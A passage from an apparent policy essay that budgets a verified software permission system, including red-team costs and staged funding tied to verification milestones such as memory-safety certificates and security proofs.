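| Integration and testing | Twice the first item, as in Amazon's division of labor | $4.2 million |
| Three red-team rounds | Six people for six weeks each time, at $200 an hour | $0.9 million |
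| Upkeep for five years | Two engineers at $250,000 a year each | $2.5 million |
| Total | | $9.7 million |

AI tools could greatly reduce the first item, but integrating the system with many different tools could cost more than it did at Amazon. If the first user pays for integration and testing, the grant falls to $5.5 million. The payment would also be a good sign that the company intends to use the system.

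The philanthropy could release the money in stages. Shull proposes five levels for military software, each with a concrete deliverable from the contractor. The first two levels require automatically generated descriptions of the system's architecture and of the inputs that each part should accept. The third requires a certificate of memory safety, the fourth a set of proofs of chosen properties, and the fifth a full specification with proofs of security against defined attackers. The permission system could go into limited use at the third level, so the user would find practical problems before the team finished the most expensive proofs. If no company has signed up by the end of the second level, the philanthropy should stop funding the project.

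The five years of upkeep should begin when the system enters regular use, with the money already in a separate account. From the third year, companies that use the system could match the grant, and the foundation that maintains it could use the savings to extend the period. The maintainers would rerun the proofs after every change and hire a new red team each year, since the first team's failure to break the system is little evidence that it can withstand attacks nobody had thought of at the time.
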